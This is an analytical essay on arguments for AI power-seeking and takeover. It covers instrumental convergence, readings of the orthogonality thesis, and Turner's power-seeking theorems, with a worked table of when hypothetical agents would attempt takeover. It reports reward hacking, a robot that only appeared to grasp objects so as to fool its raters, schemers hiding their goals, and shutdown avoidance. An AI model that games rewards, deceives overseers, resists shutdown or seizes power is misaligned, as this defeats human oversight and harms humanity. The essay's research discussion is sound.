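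One objection is that people are clever planners, yet most don't seem to seek power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes. Most people don't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, because it probably wouldn't be worth the effort, but most would walk across the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

### Wanting money without robbing banks

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who crosses the street for a cheque gives up only a minute of his time, while a bank robber may have to give up much that he values even if he runs no risk.

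Goal Realization doesn't directly imply Goal Pursuit, because an agent has many goals, and a good means to one can severely damage another. To infer what the agent will do from what is useful to it, a defender also needs a claim about its other goals and how much they matter to it. Many arguments for this step also assume, as Russell's coffee example did, that the agent optimises for its goals. Thorstad says that this may not be obvious, but he doesn't contest it.

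Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument, because it is about how far agents will go. Thorstad wants his salary every month, but hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people would fail if they tried, but he thinks most also find the prospect unappealing. So a defender has to show that AI agents will care so little about people that they'll accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to gain power. The billion-dollar cheque example doesn't show this, because picking up the cheque hurts nobody.

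Defenders could object that Thorstad asks for too much. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about some deployed systems, and one system might be enough for catastrophe if it could win alone. If a thousand systems each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to overthrow humanity, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

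The objection is fair, but it makes the argument depend less on convergence, because a defender who raises it no longer needs most goals to lead to takeover. The defender instead has to estimate how often developers will produce the exceptional agent, and whether the other 999 systems would help stop it.

### The argument from misalignment

According to Thorstad, one of the most common informal arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit relies on misalignment. He finds it in work by Carlsmith and Leonard Dung, and in a chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Its first premise, Misaligned Deployment, is that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. Its second, Misaligned Disempowerment, is that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

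Whether both premises are true depends on how badly misaligned the agents have to be. If any undesirable or unintended goal counts, however mild, Misaligned Deployment is almost certainly true. Thorstad's example is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But there's no reason to expect that system to overthrow humanity, so Misaligned Disempowerment has no support. If "misaligned" means having much worse goals, Misaligned Disempowerment becomes plausible, but we can no longer safely assume Misaligned Deployment.

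Thorstad suggests two ways to say how bad the misalignment has to be.

- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the agent thinks human disempowerment is much less bad than it should.
- **Rapid swamping:** the agent values some other goal so steeply that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of human disempowerment.

Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and also wants people to remain in charge. It underweights disempowerment if it barely minds people losing control. Swamping can happen even if it minds quite a lot, as long as it values each extra cure highly enough and could get enough extra cures by taking over.

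### From bad rewards to bad goals

One reason to expect serious misalignment is reward mis-specification, in which designers reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the agent went round in circles, crashing and setting itself on fire, and never headed for the finish line, because circling earned the most points.

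Another ground is goal misgeneralisation. An agent can do well in training by pursuing a goal that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad cites an agent trained to open chests with keys. In places with lots of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

Flawed objectives and goal misgeneralisation are both real problems, but these examples fall far short of humans losing control. In 2023 Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flawed objectives, though she knew of no catastrophic case. She found only a few examples of goal misgeneralisation, and people could reasonably disagree about how to interpret them.

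The more frightening examples are hypothetical. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad replies that this would make sense if designers had to hard-code goals as crude instructions, but that we can't assume a superintelligent system would have such a primitive grasp of what people mean. Language models already understand a good deal of morality, and GPT-4o rejected the tumour plan when he asked about it.

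He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. A simple agent can learn to pursue keys for their own sake, but a model trained on text about nearly everything can explain why that would be a mistake.

Carlsmith's 2021 report already contained part of a reply. He expects capable systems to understand ideas such as helpfulness and what humans would want, because such understanding is probably part of being capable. He worries about whether they will pursue these things for their own sake. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, for example, can predict people's moral judgements without sharing them. The possibility reading allows for such a system but doesn't imply that it is likely.

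Training by human feedback can also reward behaviour that people might not rate highly if they fully understood it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system trained in this way to grasp an object learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it was grasping. He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems become too sophisticated for people to follow. Hadshar cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents with mis-specified goals strayed further from the intended ones, sometimes very suddenly. These results suggest that greater capability won't make every kind of misalignment milder, though they don't contradict Thorstad's point about goal misgeneralisation, which is a different problem.

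Carlsmith argues that even a perfect reward might not be enough, because training selects systems that perform well, whatever goals lead them to do so. The usual comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people use contraception and don't think they are making a mistake. Humans are highly intelligent and have very varied experience, so neither intelligence nor varied experience guarantees that agents' goals will match what they were selected for. Thorstad could answer that AI developers, unlike evolution, can look for bad goals and correct them.

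Thorstad reports that Ngo and Bales think developers may find this difficult. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, and a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide it. We should therefore expect reassuring answers from models with bad goals as well as from those with good goals, which makes such answers weaker evidence of safety but not evidence that the goals are bad.

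These replies show that Thorstad can't rule out misalignment reaching either of his thresholds by pointing to how much language models understand, but none of them shows that it probably will.

### How easy would takeover be?

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, says the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI wouldn't have to worry about failing, and it could get around most of its own scruples. If it had a strict rule against lying, for example, it could look for a plan that involved nothing it counted as a lie. It would then need only a slight preference for the world after takeover, so defenders of the argument wouldn't have to assume it was badly misaligned.

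If takeover is harder, whether an AI would attempt it depends on the details of its goals and situation. Carlsmith considers a version of Bostrom's paperclip counter that wants only one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking it. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure the paperclip exists. If there is a 1% chance that a takeover attempt fails and gets the paperclip destroyed, trying makes the AI less likely to get what it wants.

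In another example, you want to make one paperclip and spend the next week with your family. To take over the world, you would have to leave home for a month of hacking and building infrastructure. You would probably stay home, even if you had no moral objection to taking over.

In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith says he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. He now compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. In one example, an employee is thinking of hacking her company's payment system, with roughly an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she would enjoy the money while living abroad under a false name, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. The money would be useful to her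 in any case, so we can infer very little from its usefulness about what she'll do.

Carlsmith thinks it likely that people will build AI agents that make long-term plans and care about outcomes. He finds it much less clear that these agents' incentives would favour seizing power, even if they were superintelligent, and he credits earlier critics, including Thorstad, with similar objections. He still thinks humanity is heading for a situation in which it stays in control only if AI systems choose not to seek power or people restrict their options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

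An AI with strange goals might prefer trade to takeover, even if takeover would be easy. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay pointed out that an AI could lawfully sell its services and use the money to buy a huge number of paperclips. An AI that seized power by force would have to pay for a war and might lose it.

### Two agents that could take over

The following example is the author's own, and the numbers are invented. An agent can carry on peacefully or try to take over. If it tries and fails, it gets 0. If it succeeds, it gets whatever its goal is then worth, minus 20 points, because it dislikes human disempowerment by that amount. It chooses the option with the higher expected value. Let N be the value of carrying on and T the value of a successful takeover after the deduction. The agent tries to take over if its chance of success, p, is high enough that

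pT > N.

One agent has a goal that saturates, meaning it has little left to gain once the goal is nearly complete. It might want to cure a hundred particular diseases, of which it can cure 95 with human cooperation and could cure all 100 after a takeover. Another agent's goal is linear in resources, so twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. It might want as many paperclip factories as possible, and it has 100 now and could have a billion after a takeover. The table includes some variations.

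| Agent | Value of carrying on (N) | Value of successful takeover (T) | Tries if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating goal | 95 | 100 − 20 = 80 | Never tries |
| Saturating goal, but dislikes disempowerment by only 3 | 95 | 100 − 3 = 97 | 98% |
| Linear goal | 100 | 1,000,000,000 − 20 = 999,999,980 | About one in ten million |
| Linear goal, with a lawful way to get half a billion factories | 500,000,000 | 999,999,980 | About 50% |
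| Saturating goal, plus the linear goal at a millionth of the weight | About 95 | 100 + 1,000 − 20 = 1,080 | About 9% |

The agent with the saturating goal doesn't try to take over even if it's certain to succeed, because it would lose 20 points to gain 5. If it underweighted disempowerment, disliking it by less than 5 points, it might attempt an easy takeover. Even then it would need to be almost sure of winning, because if it failed, it would lose the chance to cure 95 diseases peacefully.

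The agent with the linear goal dislikes disempowerment by the same 20 points, but they make almost no difference to its choice. It would turn down a takeover with a 50% chance of success only if it disliked disempowerment by more than 999,999,800 points. This is rapid swamping, and a developer might not notice it in ordinary use, because the agent never has a chance to gain a billion of anything there.

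Defenders have good reason to worry about the last row. An agent that cares almost entirely about curing diseases, with only a trace of the linear goal, would try to take over if its chance of success were about one in eleven. If the linear goal had a billionth of the weight, the agent would never try. Nobody can measure an AI's goals this precisely. The example assumes that the agent weighs its goals by adding them up. A strict rule against disempowering people would stop both agents, unless they found a plan that the rule didn't cover.

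There isn't much evidence about which kind of goal future AI systems will have. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments are weak here because they often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Companies want agents that can help a business grow over five years or manage someone's retirement savings, which gives them a reason to give AI some long-term goals, but not unlimited ones. An unlimited goal could still appear by accident. For instance, Carlsmith suggests that an AI might take harmlessness to include preventing harm in the distant future.

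The possibility reading allows every agent in the table. Goal Realization is true of the saturating agent too, since a takeover would let it cure the last five diseases. Someone could therefore accept both weak readings without knowing whether to expect an agent that never tries to take over or one that tries when the odds are ten million to one against success. Which to expect depends on the shape of the agent's goals and how much weight it gives each. The independence reading wouldn't settle this either, because if we can learn almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, we have to look at how people train it.

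Bales and colleagues therefore recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a comparison he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to think that a particular car won't work, because its makers chose the arrangement. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's goals well enough for the comparison to hold.

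## Do proponents defend one reading and use another?

Someone who accepts both weak readings still needs evidence about how people build and train AI before concluding that it's dangerous. Some critics say proponents hide this gap by arguing for the possibility reading, which is easy to defend, and then writing as if they had shown that dangerous AI is likely. That would make orthogonality a motte-and-bailey doctrine in Shackel's sense.

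Sasha Cooper made the most detailed version of this charge in 2022. Cooper was writing for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom treat AI risk as a top priority. Cooper thinks that they run together three claims:

- **Possibility.** Almost any goal could go with high intelligence, so a clever AI won't necessarily be friendly.
- **Substantial risk.** There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so people should be cautious until they can be very confident that it won't be.
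- **Independence.** We should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and goals, so AI alignment is extremely unlikely.

Cooper finds the possibility claim trivial to defend, the claim of substantial risk plausible but contestable, and the independence claim much harder to defend. Arguments for possibility have almost no bearing on the other two claims, which need their own evidence. Cooper doesn't estimate how likely unfriendly AI is, but worries that confusing these claims makes people overestimate the likelihood and so neglect other causes.

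An AI's goals can be independent of its intelligence without being random. Suppose developers give 95% of their AI systems decent goals, and intelligence makes no difference to which systems get them. Then 95% of the superintelligent systems will have decent goals too. Getting from independence to near-certain disaster requires the further assumption that an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. The orthogonality thesis doesn't include that assumption, even on its strong reading.

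Cooper also describes ways the goals of advanced AIs could turn out similar. The most important is that nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, and giving it such goals may not be much harder than giving it any others. An AI might also need some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well. Or the only practical way to build a general intelligence might be to copy an evolved brain, including its motives. Cooper doesn't say how likely any of these is, only that arguments about possible minds can't rule them out.

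### Two small polls

Cooper began to worry about this after several conversations in which people answered doubts about AI risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's remark that intelligence and motivation are like perpendicular axes on a graph. To find out how common the confusion was, Cooper ran two polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose an option saying there is "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility.

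These polls are weak evidence. Someone pointed out that "no relationship" could mean that neither thing logically implies the other, which is close to the possibility reading. In the other poll, an early comment called the statistical reading clearly false, which probably put people off choosing it. In one poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to be about independence, and in the other at most 3 of 13 did. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the wording or the comment probably mattered a great deal. The polls also asked what the thesis means, and a person can know that and still use it badly in an argument. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists familiar with the thesis took it to be about independence.

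The word "orthogonal" makes the confusion easy. In geometry it means "at right angles", but in statistics people often use it to mean "uncorrelated".

### From "could" to "may"

Cooper blames Bostrom's and Armstrong's language but doesn't accuse them of trying to mislead anyone. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says the thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals", which does sound like the independence reading. But he uses the phrase while arguing that we may still be able to predict a superintelligent agent's behaviour from other facts, such as who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. So he isn't treating its goals as a random draw.

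The AI researcher Nora Belrose makes a more serious charge against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She says that chapters 7 and 8, on the most straightforward reading, commit a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". She thinks he would otherwise have had little need to bring up the orthogonality thesis, because it is such a weak claim.

The passage most relevant to her charge is about a superintelligence that wants only to calculate pi. In a similar passage at the end of the 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that such a mind is no less possible than one with humane values and "probably technically easier" to build. In the book he writes that building one is "in fact technically a lot easier". He infers from this that, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it, the first superintelligence "may" end up with an arbitrary or very simple final goal of this kind.

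Bostrom goes from what is possible to what may happen here, but he supports the step, in a single clause, with the premise that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than humane ones. His conclusion is also weaker than Cooper's independence claim, because he writes "may" and is describing what happens if nobody makes a special effort. It is closer to the claim of substantial risk.

Someone who defended Bostrom against Belrose on these grounds still thought the extra premise was wrong. They also thought Bostrom was partly to blame for likely misreadings, because he hadn't explicitly warned readers against the fallacy. That seems fair, since a reader who has just learned that almost any goal is possible can easily miss that the next sentence depends on another premise.

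The premise is most plausible if designers write an AI's goal by hand. A short program can define the digits of pi, and nobody knows how to write one that defines human welfare. But developers train a language model on a huge amount of human writing and then on people's judgements of its answers, and neither stage favours a goal like calculating pi. The resulting goals might still be bad, but the fact that some bad goals are simple to define is no longer much of a reason to expect that.

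### "Implying"

In his definition of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom uses the word "implying" to move from the claim that certain goals are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. He also states the conclusion with different strengths in different places. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". When he introduces the thesis, he says that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain goals. In the thesis itself, he writes "many" instead of "almost any".

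His argument for the step is that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it achieve its goals, and so to act accordingly. This addresses agents that aren't intelligent enough to notice that money would be useful, but not agents that notice and hold back because of something else they care about. Thorstad separates Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit because of such agents.

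Bostrom's examples make this omission hard to see. A machine that cares only about the decimals of pi has no other goal to hold it back, so the inference is sound for that machine. But Bostrom states the thesis for a wide range of final goals, and most of the agents we know have many goals at once. So he does take the step, and he argues for part of it.

### Armstrong's two wordings

Armstrong claims that high-intelligence agents with more or less any goal "can exist". When he turns to agents that people could build, he switches to what he calls a "still weaker" thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but finds it more natural to read him as saying that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

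The word "could" supports the modest interpretation. If a funeral's dress code allowed any colour, guests could wear any colour, but most would still wear black. Armstrong's arguments also fit the modest interpretation. In one, he imagines a superintelligent "oracle" that only answers questions. If someone could build it, they could attach it to a less intelligent AI with any goal they liked, and the AI would ask the oracle which action best served that goal. This shows that such a combination of goal and intelligence is achievable, but not that anyone is likely to build it.

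The opening of the published version of *General purpose intelligence* is harder to defend. Armstrong lists famous scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton), and says these examples hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect people's ethics. This is a statistical claim about real people, based on a handful of cases. He then quotes Bostrom's thesis and defends a claim about which agents can exist. He doesn't use the scientists as a premise later, so he only suggests the independence reading, though he does so on the first page.

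Armstrong's choice of which view to argue against has a similar effect. He argues mainly against "convergence", the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Cooper points out that this claim could be false even if their goals were strongly correlated. Human goals, for example, vary a great deal, yet most parents want their children to be healthy.

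An earlier draft of Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* included a section on how likely different goals are, called "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". He argued that since we didn't yet know how people would build advanced AI, we had to treat almost any goal as open. But as people learned more about the methods and aims of AI developers, he expected the thesis to weaken, and to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first human-level AIs. By then, the most likely result would be an AI with either the goals its designers wanted or specific bad goals that came from specific mistakes.

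The published version lacks that section, which would have made it much harder for readers to think that Armstrong believed in permanent independence. Instead, it has a short section explaining that, for AI designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### The sentences Cooper quotes

Cooper later added three examples of prominent people who seemed to be using the independence reading.

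One example comes from a paper by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues, who compare spending on AI safety with spending on foods that people could still produce after a global catastrophe. They write that "the goals of the intelligence are essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom's paper. "Arbitrary" is ambiguous in much the same way as "orthogonal". A proof about an arbitrary number holds for whichever number you pick, whereas an arbitrary decision is one made for no good reason. But Denkenberger and colleagues say what the goals "are", not what they could be. On a natural reading, they move from one claim to the other without an argument, and the paper they cite doesn't establish that step.

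Another is from *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill. Summarising someone else's scenario, the one most closely associated with *Superintelligence*, in which one AI improves itself until it far surpasses humanity, he writes: "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." He moves from "could" to "almost certainly", but he gives no reason for this step in that sentence and doesn't base it there on the orthogonality thesis. The claim is also less alarming than it sounds, because hardly any two people have exactly the same aims, so an AI could easily fit this description without being dangerous.

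The last is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. He asks why we should "believe we will hit the target" without a specific reason to think AI developers will sample from a tiny part of an enormous space of goals. Miles does argue for the step, by treating an AI's goals as a random draw from that space. That would be a good argument if we knew nothing about how people build AI, but developers are trying to hit the target, and they can test their systems and try again. These are specific reasons to expect better results than a random draw, though they may not be enough to expect success.

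Readers who weren't campaigning for anything also mixed different claims when stating the orthogonality thesis. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that cognitive abilities are "largely independent from" a system's final goals and "do not determine" them. These claims differ, since a person's height doesn't determine their weight, but the two are not largely independent.

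Sandberg knew this work closely enough that the mismatch is hard to blame on careless reading. He had written a paper with Armstrong and Bostrom in 2012, and Armstrong thanks him in the acknowledgements of *General purpose intelligence*. By Shackel's standard, the doctrine has a problem if some proponents argue for the motte while others rely on the bailey, even if no individual commits a fallacy.

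### What the weak reading is good for

Belrose wonders why anyone would bring up such a weak thesis unless they had a stronger one in mind. The best answer is that some people deny the weak thesis. Armstrong wrote his draft to oppose the instinctive view that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He said the paper would succeed if it forced people who held this view to argue for it instead of assuming it.

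He was arguing against a view that people held. In the published version he discusses András Kornai, who took the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* as a starting point for thinking about AI. Gewirth argued that every agent must, on pain of inconsistency, respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, a superintelligent AI that reasons consistently will respect our rights. Yudkowsky once had a similar hope. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* cites one of his early arguments as evidence that people tried to prove that building AI was a good idea whatever its goals.

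The possibility reading is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, since a single possible counterexample disproves it. It isn't enough to refute the weaker claims that intelligent systems will probably have good goals, or that developers can train an AI to work out what is good and act on it. A commenter on the reply to Belrose made this objection and gave the example of constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles.

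Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that great intelligence guarantees good goals, and a 20% chance of an AI with terrible goals if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the possibility reading convinces her that there is no guarantee, her estimate rises to 20%. That argument can't raise it any further, because the 20% came from her beliefs about how people build AI.

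Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can say they meant only to remove a false reassurance, but then they can't also count the thesis as evidence that bad goals are likely. Cooper concludes that people should mention it sparingly, if at all. This advice goes too far if some people still expect intelligence alone to make AI good, but it's reasonable for a conversation with someone who already agrees that nothing guarantees good goals and doubts only that bad ones are likely.

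### Where Yudkowsky and Soares get their probabilities

A second defence is that proponents get their probabilities from separate premises about training. Yudkowsky is a good test case for this because few people are more confident that advanced AI would be disastrous.

Yudkowsky's account of the thesis on Arbital supports this defence, since both forms of the thesis are about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. His terms may still have contributed to the confusion, because a reader who hears that he holds the "strong form" of orthogonality could easily assume he holds the independence reading.

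In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025) reports their view that losing control is the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. This claim is much stronger than Bostrom's "may", so if they had inferred it from the possibility reading, Cooper's charge would be entirely right.

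*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes them for arguing weakly for a claim about training, not for switching between two readings of orthogonality. It takes the book's central thesis to be that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It identifies the analogy with human evolution, which Carlsmith also uses, as the support for this thesis. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their premises clearly or offer a theory that evidence could refute.

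So the defence works for the book, but a similar problem can arise in the premise about training. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would aim at anything other than what its developers trained it to aim at. Their short answer is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This narrows the question from all possible goals to those that would lead to good results in training. But anyone who concludes from this answer alone that the AI will probably have some other goal is still inferring what is likely from what is possible.

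In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Quintin Pope attack a closely related argument, which concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share our goals while planning to gain power. The argument starts from the observation that a schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals, while a non-schemer must have benign ones, so there are "more" possible schemers.

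Fitting a curve to points on a graph shows why such counts can mislead. If five points lie on a straight line, that line passes through all of them, but so do infinitely many wiggly curves. Someone who went by the count would strongly expect a wiggly curve, yet a fitting method that favors simple curves will pick the straight line every time. The result depends on which curves the method favors, and we can't learn that by counting them.

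Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their worry is precisely about which goals training favors. Their comparison with evolution is a better argument than counting, because it is about what a real selection process produced. But it's a single example, and evolution differs from AI training in many ways. Whether their confidence is justified depends on how strongly that example supports it, and the orthogonality thesis adds no support.

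### Does anyone hold the independence reading?

Defenders sometimes accuse critics, in turn, of attacking a claim that nobody believes. Taken literally, the claim that intelligence and goals are completely independent is absurd. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and some of them presumably wanted to isolate it. If intelligence had no bearing on goals, a superintelligence would be just as likely to want this, even though it would know that phlogiston doesn't exist.

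The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks accepting it would mean giving up the idea that education and knowledge can improve people morally. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky is committed to giving up that idea, since education may make most people kinder even if an educated person can be cruel. However, Armstrong's remarks about scientists come close to the view Aaronson rejects, although they are about intelligence, not education.

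Belrose also rejects Yudkowsky's no-extra-difficulty form, which he certainly holds. She argues that knowledge and skills aren't neutral between goals, and that some goals are much harder to give an AI because there is less training data for them. For example, a developer could find millions of pages about curing diseases and almost none about covering the sea floor with spirals. Bostrom's defender replied that this affects how competently an AI pursues a goal more than whether it pursues the goal at all. Yudkowsky could add that his claim covers all possible designs, while a shortage of data is a problem for one way of building AI. But then his claim would be less informative about the systems people are actually building.

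Among the people discussed here, Miles comes closest to arguing for the independence reading, and he accepts that evidence could change his mind. Most of the others either state the possibility reading carefully or write a loose sentence that suggests something stronger. The charge of defending one reading and using another is therefore fair to some uses of the orthogonality thesis, and to the word "implying" in the convergence thesis. It isn't fair to the most confident pessimists, Yudkowsky and Soares. Their conclusion is at least as strong as the one Cooper objects to, but they reach it through claims about training, so refuting them requires showing that those claims are wrong.

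## Do the power-seeking theorems prove a strong reading?

Russell devised his coffee robot to illustrate a point, so it doesn't answer Zador's question about how often the world resembles such a model. Several researchers have since tried to prove the more general claim that power is useful for most goals. If they could also prove that agents with most goals would seek power, defenders of the convergence thesis would no longer have to infer what agents will do from what is useful to them.

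Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They argue, partly in reply to LeCun and Zador, that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of many environments, and that an agent doesn't need humanlike instincts to have it.

### The model

The agents in the power-seeking theorems, like Russell's robot, act in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with a finite number of states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

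Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway and from there into room A or room B, where it stays. "Off" is a state like the others, so it can carry a reward that the agent collects at every step it spends there. Although the machine isn't running, this reward is a way of describing a goal that favours being off.

To score a plan, Turner and colleagues count the agent's visits to each state, giving later visits less weight. With γ = 0.9, if the agent goes to room A and stays there, the weighted count is 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the hallway and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for room A. If it switches itself off, the count is 1 for the fork and 9 for Off. The plan's value is the sum of each state's weighted count times its reward. If the reward is 3 in room A, 2 in Off and 0 in the fork and hallway, going to room A is worth 24.3 and switching off is worth 18.

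Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in s, V* is the value of the best plan starting from s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into a rate per step, so power does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If the best an agent can do is collect a reward of 2 at every future step, its power is 2 for any γ.

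This average depends on which goals we include. If we include only goals that reward Off and no other state, Off is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states without choosing a convenient set of goals.

### Shuffling the rewards

They solve this by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to Off, room A and room B, and the agent is patient. The extra step through the hallway then hardly matters, so the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. There are six possible arrangements of the rewards.

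| Reward on Off | Reward on room A | Reward on room B | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stays on, goes to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stays on, goes to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays on, goes to B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stays on, goes to A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switches off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switches off |

The agent stays on in 4 of the 6 arrangements. The particular numbers don't matter. When Off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with room A's makes room A the best place, and swapping it with room B's makes room B the best. So for every arrangement that favours switching off, there are two that favour staying on. With 99 rooms, 99 arrangements in every 100 would favour staying on.

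The hallway also has more power than Off. Averaged over the six arrangements, Off has a power of 2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. The hallway has a power of 8/3 (about 2.67), because the agent can pick the better room.

But the result depends on how patient the agent is. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 3 in a room is worth only 1.5 to the agent at the fork, because it has to walk down the hallway first. A reward of 2 on Off is worth 2. The agent then stays on in only 2 of the 6 arrangements.

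### The two theorems

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, "most" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its shufflings favor the power-seeking option as favor the alternative. The theorems don't require that nearly all of them do.

- **States with more options have more power.** Suppose that, after we relabel some of the states, everything an agent can do from state X is also something it can do from state Y. Then Y has at least as much power as X on most shufflings.
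- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then going into the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal on most shufflings.

Both results hold at every discount factor, but only if the copy matches step by step, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have such exact symmetries. In the example above, the hallway breaks the match because the agent can be off after one step but needs two to reach a room. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Delays don't matter to those agents, so we need to compare only the places where they could end up. Such agents tend not to stay for good in any one particular state, and an agent that is off can't go anywhere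 else, so most shufflings make it avoid being switched off.

One example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. If he dies, the game stays on one final screen forever, but while he lives he can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most shufflings of the reward function, even though most of the shuffled functions look nothing like the game's real score.

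The power-seeking theorems are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. So the theorems identify which environments favor keeping options open, and they cover far more goals than Russell's coffee example.

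### Agents that aren't optimal

The agents in these theorems are optimal, like Russell's robot, but real agents often aren't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability.

Suppose an agent is playing Pac-Man, and its choices depend on some setting, such as its reward function. A setting is bad if it leads Pac-Man into the ghost. The agent is retargetable if we can rearrange each bad setting into one where he survives. If each bad setting has n such rearrangements, and no two bad settings share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

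An agent can meet this condition without maximising anything. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, an agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six numbers keep it alive. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever the number isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early method for training game-playing agents, never produced an agent that left the first room, so changing the reward could not get one to leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much better, and changing the reward probably changes where its agents go. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks.

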